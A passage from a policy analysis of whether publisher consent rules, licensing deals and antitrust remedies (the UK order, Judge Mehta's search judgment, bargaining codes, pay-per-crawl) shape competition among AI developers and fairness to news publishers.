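Companies that do own platforms have had mixed results. xAI, which develops Grok, belongs to the same corporate group as X and can train on posts that X can keep from competitors. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the *International Business Times UK* reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Meta has Facebook and Instagram posts, but these were evidently no replacement for professional news. In December 2025 it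 signed licences with seven publishers, including Fox News and *USA Today*'s owner, to bring their work into its Llama model. Microsoft has a search index and LinkedIn but still depends heavily on models from other companies.

| Developer | Data from its own platforms | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Search index, YouTube | Platform data and a leading model go together here |
| xAI | Posts on X | Near-exclusive data did not produce the best model |
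| Meta | Posts on Facebook and Instagram | It still bought news from publishers |
| Microsoft | Bing index, LinkedIn | A similar coupling without a similar lead |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | None at the start; users' conversations now | Platform data were not necessary |

This comparison covers only a handful of companies, and they differ in much besides data. xAI might be further behind without X's posts, and Google might lead because of its chips and researchers rather than Googlebot. Still, if exclusive data were decisive, the companies would rank differently.

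Other inputs can also make up for missing pages. A developer can use one model to write training material for another (synthetic data), or train a model by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Neither method requires a publisher's consent, but both take a lot of computing and improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge of current events. Talented researchers also help by finding ways to get more from the same text and chips.

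Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the advantage further. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months, and most come from Chinese companies. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. A start-up can build its assistant on such a model without collecting any training text itself, so it mainly needs content for grounding.

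Even a real difference in quality may matter less than placement, which ICLE regards as the main competition problem. According to ICLE, more than 2.5 billion people see AI Overviews each month. Google reaches them through its search page, regardless of what it pays for the content.

### When consent rules protect the leaders

Some rules meant to help publishers could entrench established developers as a group, because every developer has to comply and the cost falls hardest on a company with few users and no archive.

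Flat licence fees are harder for small developers to cover. At the reported prices, licensing content from News Corp, *The New York Times* and Reddit would cost about $130 million a year in total. That is 26 cents per user for a developer with 500 million users, but $65 per user for a newcomer with 2 million, which is probably more than the newcomer earns from each. Sellers might charge a small company less, but a publisher has little reason to spend weeks negotiating with a buyer that may not survive the year.

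Newcomers can more easily afford to pay by use than to pay a large fixed fee. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, described Microsoft's marketplace as "a la carte", in contrast to his company's "all you can eat" deal with OpenAI, according to Digiday. In such a marketplace, a start-up that answers a thousandth as many questions as a larger rival would pay roughly a thousandth as much. Google's pay-per-contribution scheme also avoids a large fixed fee, but only Google's products use it.

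According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI seems to sign one licence per country, usually with the largest publisher. That leaves many publishers free to sell to others, but the best-known title in each country may already have a wealthy customer when a start-up seeks a licence. If that publisher also blocks every other crawler, the combination may do more to shut out a small developer than Google's bundled consent does.

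The leaders also benefit from their early start. A company that copied a newspaper's archive in 2021 can keep the models it trained on those articles, while a company that starts in 2026 finds that the newspaper's robots.txt file forbids copying them. Open datasets reduce this advantage because they contain pages collected before sites blocked crawlers. A newcomer's legal right to use those pages can depend on the country and on unsettled questions of copyright. ICLE acknowledges that copyright can be a substantial barrier to entry for AI developers.

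Private gatekeepers may add a further hurdle. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label for crawlers that serve both search and training, as part of an approach the company shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Under the "Disallow AI Training" setting, crawlers with the label may still visit for search, but Cloudflare blocks other crawlers that collect for training. A small search engine that used one crawler for both jobs would lose access to those sites until it built a second crawler or received the label, which the large companies already have.

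The risk of entrenchment depends on how a rule works. The UK order binds only Google, so it adds nothing to a newcomer's costs. An opt-out that every developer must respect would deprive a newcomer of some data, but the experiment with small models suggests that this would reduce general ability only slightly. A duty to pay, or to ask permission before copying anything, would be a much greater burden, because the newcomer would also have to pay or ask the sites that now refuse nobody, which are the great majority.

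### Who gains

The table shows which developers gain under three accounts of what is happening.

| Account | What has to be true | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Google's free supply | Rivals cannot get the same fresh pages, or pay much more for each answer, and users notice the difference | Google alone |
| The cost of consent | New developers need the same content and must pay similar fixed prices for it | The leading developers, Google included |
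| Replaceable content | Other pages, synthetic data and open-weight models make up for what a developer lacks | No developer, though publishers may still go unpaid |

The first account fits grounding better than training, especially grounding in breaking news and original local reporting. The third fits general training, where the measured loss from respecting opt-outs was close to zero. The second is mostly a forecast, but it would become more serious if courts decided that training requires a licence, because the established developers could afford to pay for their archives and a start-up might be unable to buy one.

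An attempt to weaken Google's advantage could strengthen OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If only Google had to pay every publisher a flat fee, publishers would be better off and Google's costs would rise relative to its rivals'. If every AI developer had to pay the same fee, the leading developers could absorb it, but new entrants would face higher costs than they do now.

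## What would other remedies change?

The UK order does not make Google pay publishers, and it gives other AI developers no new access to content or data. Other remedies would go further on one point or the other, and governments have already tried some of them in disputes over news and music.

### Asking publishers first

Under opt-in consent, Google could not use a site's pages for AI until the owner agreed. Singh and Scott Morton regard this as the least a court should order if it finds the coupling unlawful. They argue that opt-outs mostly help larger companies, which have the resources to find and understand them. They cite a count from the end of 2023, in which 57% of traditional print titles' websites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 31% of digital-only outlets.

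That comparison is between types of outlet, not sizes, and digital outlets may have wanted visitors from chatbots. Liu's finding that 89% of sites blocked no AI crawler is better evidence that the default matters. Many of those sites' owners have probably never considered whether to block crawlers, and under an opt-in rule their pages would stay out of training data until the owners opted in.

Consent can become a formality under European privacy rules. Websites need visitors' agreement to most tracking cookies, and researchers have found that many consent banners steer people towards accepting. Singh and Scott Morton expect Google to treat small publishers in the same way. They want outside experts to check the process and want publishers to understand that refusing will not affect their ranking.

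An opt-in would not solve the problem that the *Courier* and the *Herald* faced, because each would probably still join the AI Overview whatever the other did. But Google would have to ask publishers first, and might have to pay those whose material it could not get elsewhere.

Readers might be worse off too. Howell (2026), in *Google Opt-Outs*, criticises the UK order because an AI answer that omits unwilling publishers summarises a biased sample, and readers cannot tell which sources are missing. An opt-in would omit more sources, since it would exclude every owner who did nothing. However, AI answers already rely on only a handful of sources. The objection is strongest if the missing sites have something in common, for example if specialist news sites refuse while sites promoting products agree.

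### Bargaining as a group

A publisher that is free to refuse still has to negotiate with Google on its own. The CMA expects its order to improve publishers' bargaining position, and Howell agrees that it should help them in both individual and collective deals. Singh and Scott Morton doubt that a free choice is enough, because in the European dispute over snippets most publishers let Google use their work for free after it threatened them with poorer search listings.

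Another remedy would let publishers negotiate jointly with Google over AI use. Competition law normally treats a price agreement between competitors as a cartel, so publishers would need an exemption. American law already exempts labour unions and farm cooperatives, partly because individual workers and farmers have little power against large buyers.

The two newspapers show why negotiating together could work. Each gets 65 clicks a day if both stay in the overview and 100 if both leave. Together, they can threaten to leave and refuse any offer worth less than 35 clicks a day to each. A newspaper negotiating alone can't credibly make that threat, because leaving by itself would cut its clicks from 65 to 50.

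Singh and Scott Morton would limit each group to 15–20% of publishers' content, traffic or search visibility, which should keep the largest titles from dictating terms to everyone else. Publishers with similar interests could join together, so sports and financial sites worried about live use of their reports would not have to share a group with recipe sites. Agreements on subscriptions and advertising rates would remain illegal.

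The limit also weakens the groups. If ten newspapers cover the flood barrier and two of them leave together, Google can write its overview from the other eight. A group has much leverage only when its members hold most of the material on a subject. All the financial newspapers together might supply less than 20% of publishers' content but nearly all the detailed financial reporting. They could credibly threaten to leave, but they could also charge a cartel price.

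A cartel price could hurt Google's rivals as well as Google. Suppose each developer's AI use costs a newspaper 8 in lost visits, and that Google would pay up to 20 for a newspaper's articles but a small developer only 9. Competing newspapers might accept 8.50 from the small developer. A group that had to quote everyone the same price would charge 20 and sell only to Google, because it would gain 12 per newspaper, compared with 2 if it charged both developers 9. Limiting the exemption to negotiations with Google, as Singh and Scott Morton propose, avoids most of this risk.

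Collective bargaining has failed before when members could not afford to hold out, as Axel Springer's retreat in the VG Media dispute showed. The US Congress has considered several versions of a bill to let news publishers bargain jointly but has passed none.

Singh and Scott Morton also consider a single body that would negotiate for the whole industry. It would stop Google from playing publishers off against one another, but they reject the idea because it would create a second monopoly to counter the first. Large publishers might control the body, and new kinds of publisher might be left out. They add that Google would have trained on years of articles before the body existed, so publishers would have less to withhold. This is a good point about training, but Google still needs new articles for grounding.

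### Australia's bargaining code

A bargaining code requires a platform to negotiate, with arbitration if the talks fail. Australia passed one for news in February 2021. It lets publishers negotiate alone or together. If they cannot agree with the platform, each side submits a final offer and a panel normally has to choose one of the two.

Suppose the panel thinks a newspaper's articles are worth 14. If the newspaper asks for 30 and Google offers 10, the panel will choose 10 because it is closer. If the newspaper had asked for 17, it would have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate offers, and many will settle before the panel decides. The panel still needs some evidence, but only enough to form a rough idea of the right price.

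The code applies only to platforms that the government designates, and the government never designated one. The threat of designation led to more than 30 agreements with Google and Meta within about two years. Rod Sims, who ran the competition authority that designed the code, put their value at more than A$200 million a year. Singh and Scott Morton report that the code's effects were positive overall, but that small publishers were less able to negotiate and often did not know that they could negotiate together.

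The code's weakness is that a platform can stop carrying news. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, until the government agreed to amendments. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, and that December the government responded with a plan to charge large platforms that do not pay publishers. Meta has blocked news in Canada since August 2023 to avoid a similar law, while Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year.

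A threat by Google to withdraw would be weaker in a dispute over AI answers. If it dropped all Australian news from its overviews but kept the ordinary listings, publishers would probably win back some readers. The threat would work if Google could drop only the newspapers that ask for payment, because readers would get the same facts from the others. A code for AI would therefore need to forbid such retaliation. It would first have to separate AI use from search, or Google could respond to a demand for payment by removing the newspaper from its search results.

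### Prices set by a court or regulator

Singh and Scott Morton's third option is for a court or regulator to set the price of using publishers' content. Their main precedent is American music licensing. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs on behalf of songwriters and music publishers, operate under court decrees that let a radio station ask a federal judge to set a reasonable fee if it cannot agree on one with them.

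A regime for AI could set one rate for everyone, or different rates depending on the type of content and how often it changes. Small publishers would gain most, because they would be paid without having to negotiate. If every developer could use the same rates, Google would also lose the advantage of getting content for free that its rivals have to buy.

The music precedent is an imperfect fit because the rate courts protect buyers from powerful sellers, while publishers want protection from a powerful buyer. The government brought cases against ASCAP and BMI because they had gathered so many songs that buyers had little choice. A closer parallel would be an industry-wide publishers' body that a judge stops from charging too much.

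Setting the right price would be hard. Judges in music cases can look at decades of earlier licences, whereas few AI licences have published prices and most cover only large publishers. A bad formula could also encourage people to publish junk pages. If every page that contributed to an answer earned a tenth of a cent, someone could use AI to generate a million pages for very little money and wait for some of them to be used. Singh and Scott Morton accept that rates could quickly go out of date and that judges would need to build up expertise, so they suggest a specialised court. They think the alternatives are just as risky.

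An American antitrust judge might be reluctant to take on the job. The Supreme Court warned in its 2004 *Trinko* decision that courts should not impose duties to deal that they cannot adequately supervise. The music decrees avoided that difficulty because the organisations agreed to them in settlements.

### Sharing Google's search data

Judge Mehta's remedies for Google's search monopoly focused on its rivals. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or its Gemini app. He let it keep Chrome and continue paying companies such as Apple to feature its search engine. He also ordered it to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors" and to supply them with search results.

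He relied partly on testimony about the "80–20 problem". A company can build an index that answers about 80% of queries fairly quickly, but the rest depend on obscure pages that it may not know exist. Nick Turley of OpenAI said access to Google's index data would speed up his company's own index. Eddy Cue of Apple said the size of their indexes was the only thing keeping AI products from potentially challenging Google. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, but their evidence fits the earlier finding that rivals are more likely to lack rare pages for grounding than common text for training.

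The judge gave the government less than it wanted. He refused to make Google share its scores for the quality and popularity of pages because the first rested mainly on its own engineering and the evidence on the second was thin. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December, Google must provide the following for each page in its web index:

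- an identifier, with a note of any duplicates, and the page's address
- the dates when Google first saw the page and last crawled it
- a spam score and a marker for the type of device

Competitors receive a list of pages but not the text on them, and they pay only what it costs Google to supply this data. Google must also share, at least twice, data about users' searches that it uses in two of its ranking systems.

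The second form of help is syndication, in which Google sends a competitor its ranked results in response to a user's query. The competitor can use this for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit falls each year after that. The judge expects the competitor to build its own search system in the meantime.

AI developers can qualify, although Google wanted a narrower definition. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, includes companies whose AI products answer questions on a wide range of topics as a main function. A company must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show each year that it plans to invest and compete. The judge said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble with the yearly renewal. Start-ups can also apply, though the security checks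 will be a greater burden for them.

Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that sharing would discourage Google from improving its search engine and let rivals copy instead of innovating. The government's economist replied that stronger rivals would push Google to do better. Judge Mehta narrowed the data Google must share in response to Murphy's objection, but thought competition in AI would keep Google investing. His reply is convincing for the six years the judgment lasts, since Google has much more to lose by falling behind in AI than by sharing a list of web addresses.

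### Why publishers got no opt-out

The government had also asked Judge Mehta to let publishers refuse the use of their content in individual Google products. In a May 2025 brief, the US Department of Justice (2025) argued that its publisher remedies would strengthen publishers and help rivals obtain data. The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents American news publishers, told the court that any opt-out should let publishers refuse particular uses of their content.

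Judge Mehta accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but he refused the requested opt-out because no publisher had testified and because it would not address Google's violation, which concerned its contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers. He also refused to ban exclusive deals for publishers' content because the government had not shown that Google had any. An economist testifying for Google said that "everybody's working with everybody else".

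The refusal leaves open whether the coupling itself is lawful.

### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing and syndication orders in the meantime. He declined on 7 May because the request was premature, but Google can ask again. According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, he wrote that licence terms, privacy safeguards and the choice of competitors were "far from established".

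In October, Google and the government were still arguing over how to carry out the judgment, and Google complained to the court that the government's proposals went too far (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). On appeal, Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned. The government wants it upheld, but wants to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

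Outside commentators are also divided. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticises the remedies for leaving those payments, which were central to the case, largely untouched. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) praises the judge for fitting most of the remedies to the violation and agrees with his refusal to break up Google. If the payments continue, a rival could have a better index and still struggle to reach users.

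### Does sharing help publishers?

The index data will not directly give AI developers any articles. A developer that learns of a newspaper's report on a local court case still has to fetch it from the newspaper's site, where the newspaper can block the developer's crawler. The judgment adds that Google is not transferring other people's intellectual property. But developers will find more pages, and since most sites block no AI crawler, developers will copy many of those pages without paying.

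Syndication could spread unpaid use more directly. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawlers and uses Google's Search Console setting to stay out of AI Overviews, its articles still appear in Google's ordinary results, which Google may have to send to OpenAI. A chatbot could then base an answer on the headline and any accompanying text. The judgment's syndication terms do not require competitors to respect a publisher's choices about AI, so the publisher's protection would depend on the terms of Google's existing licences.

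In the longer run, publishers could benefit from having more search engines to choose from. If Google's share of searches fell from 90% to 60%, a newspaper that left Google would lose a third fewer search visits than it would now. That would give publishers more bargaining power over every use of their content, but rivals would have to win many users within a few years.

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a similar duty. Google must give other search engines access to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms and with personal data anonymised. This helps rivals learn what people search for and which results they choose, but the article does not cover the index or publishers' pages.

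Anonymisation has been the main obstacle to sharing search data. Google initially released only queries that a minimum number of signed-in users had typed, and in 2024 DuckDuckGo estimated that this removed about 99% of queries. The rare queries that smaller search engines need most are also the hardest to share without identifying someone.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do. The questions include which data it must share, how it should anonymise them, and whether AI chatbot providers count as search engines. The Digital Markets Act allows six months for such proceedings, so the decision was due in late July. The question about chatbots matters most for AI competition, because the American judgment already includes chatbot providers.

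### Charging crawlers

Some publishers are trying to charge AI developers without waiting for a regulator. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl, which lets a site admit a crawler for free, charge it or block it. When a crawler that has to pay requests a page, the server replies with a price. If the crawler accepts, it receives the page and Cloudflare collects the payment for the publisher.

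The developer pays for each copy, so the price may have little to do with how much it uses the article. At half a cent a visit, a developer that fetched the flood-barrier story 30 times in a day would pay 15 cents, whether it used the story to answer ten questions or 10,000. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that several large publishers introduced in September 2025, lets a site state its terms in a file that robots.txt points to. The terms can include a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. Such a fee better matches the content's value to the developer, but the publisher has to trust the developer's count.

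Other tools let publishers state conditions but do not collect money for them. Creative Commons, a non-profit known for its free copyright licences, is developing signals that let a publisher ask for credit or a financial contribution. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets a site reserve its rights over text and data mining. Singh and Scott Morton suggest that a court could require Google to offer a standard menu based on such tools.

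The IETF's work on AI preferences would give all crawlers a common vocabulary, but its working group was not set up to enforce it. A stated preference has the most legal force where the law recognises it, as in the EU, where rightsholders can opt out of commercial text and data mining. In the United States, a machine-readable licence adds little if a court decides that the developer did not need a licence.

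These tools work only if the site is willing to block a crawler that does not comply. A newspaper can ask OpenAI's training crawler for half a cent and block it if OpenAI refuses, losing few readers. If it makes the same demand of Googlebot, Google can ignore it and pay nothing, because the newspaper needs the search listing it would lose by blocking Googlebot.

The UK order does not change this, because Google can still collect the page for search without paying. If Google used a separate AI crawler, publishers could charge it for each visit, though each would still worry that competitors might let it in free. Until then, payment per crawl can raise costs for Google's rivals but not for Google. It may help publishers earn money from other developers while slightly worsening the competition problem.

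A site's ability to charge can also shrink as a developer's search product grows. If ChatGPT sent a newspaper a fifth of its readers, the newspaper would find it much harder to charge or block OpenAI's search crawler.

The table sets these remedies against the two problems.

| Remedy | Unfair treatment of publishers | Exclusion of rival AI developers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | Helps owners who never act; does not set a price | Helps rivals if it binds only Google; may hurt newcomers if it binds everyone | Google steers owners into agreeing, or each publisher joins because others do |
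| Bargaining groups with a size limit | Helps, if members hold material Google cannot replace | Raises Google's costs towards those of its rivals | Too small to matter, or large enough to act as a cartel |
| One industry-wide body | Strong bargaining power, mainly for large publishers | Could price out small developers if it negotiates with them too | Creates a second monopoly |
| Bargaining code with arbitration | Helps, especially publishers that can afford to negotiate | Similar to bargaining groups | The platform drops the content |
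| Rates set by a court or regulator | Pays small publishers as well as large ones | Helps if Google pays the same rates as its rivals; costly for newcomers if the fees are flat | Wrong or outdated prices, and payments for junk |
| Sharing Google's search data | No direct help, and may spread unpaid use | Helps directly, mostly with finding rare pages | Appeals, strict anonymisation, or Google's continued hold on users |
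| Payment per crawl and machine-readable licences | Brings in money from crawlers a site can afford to block | Can raise rivals' costs while Google pays nothing | Developers refuse, or crawlers disguise themselves |
| Shared preference standards | Makes refusal simpler | Little effect | Developers ignore them |
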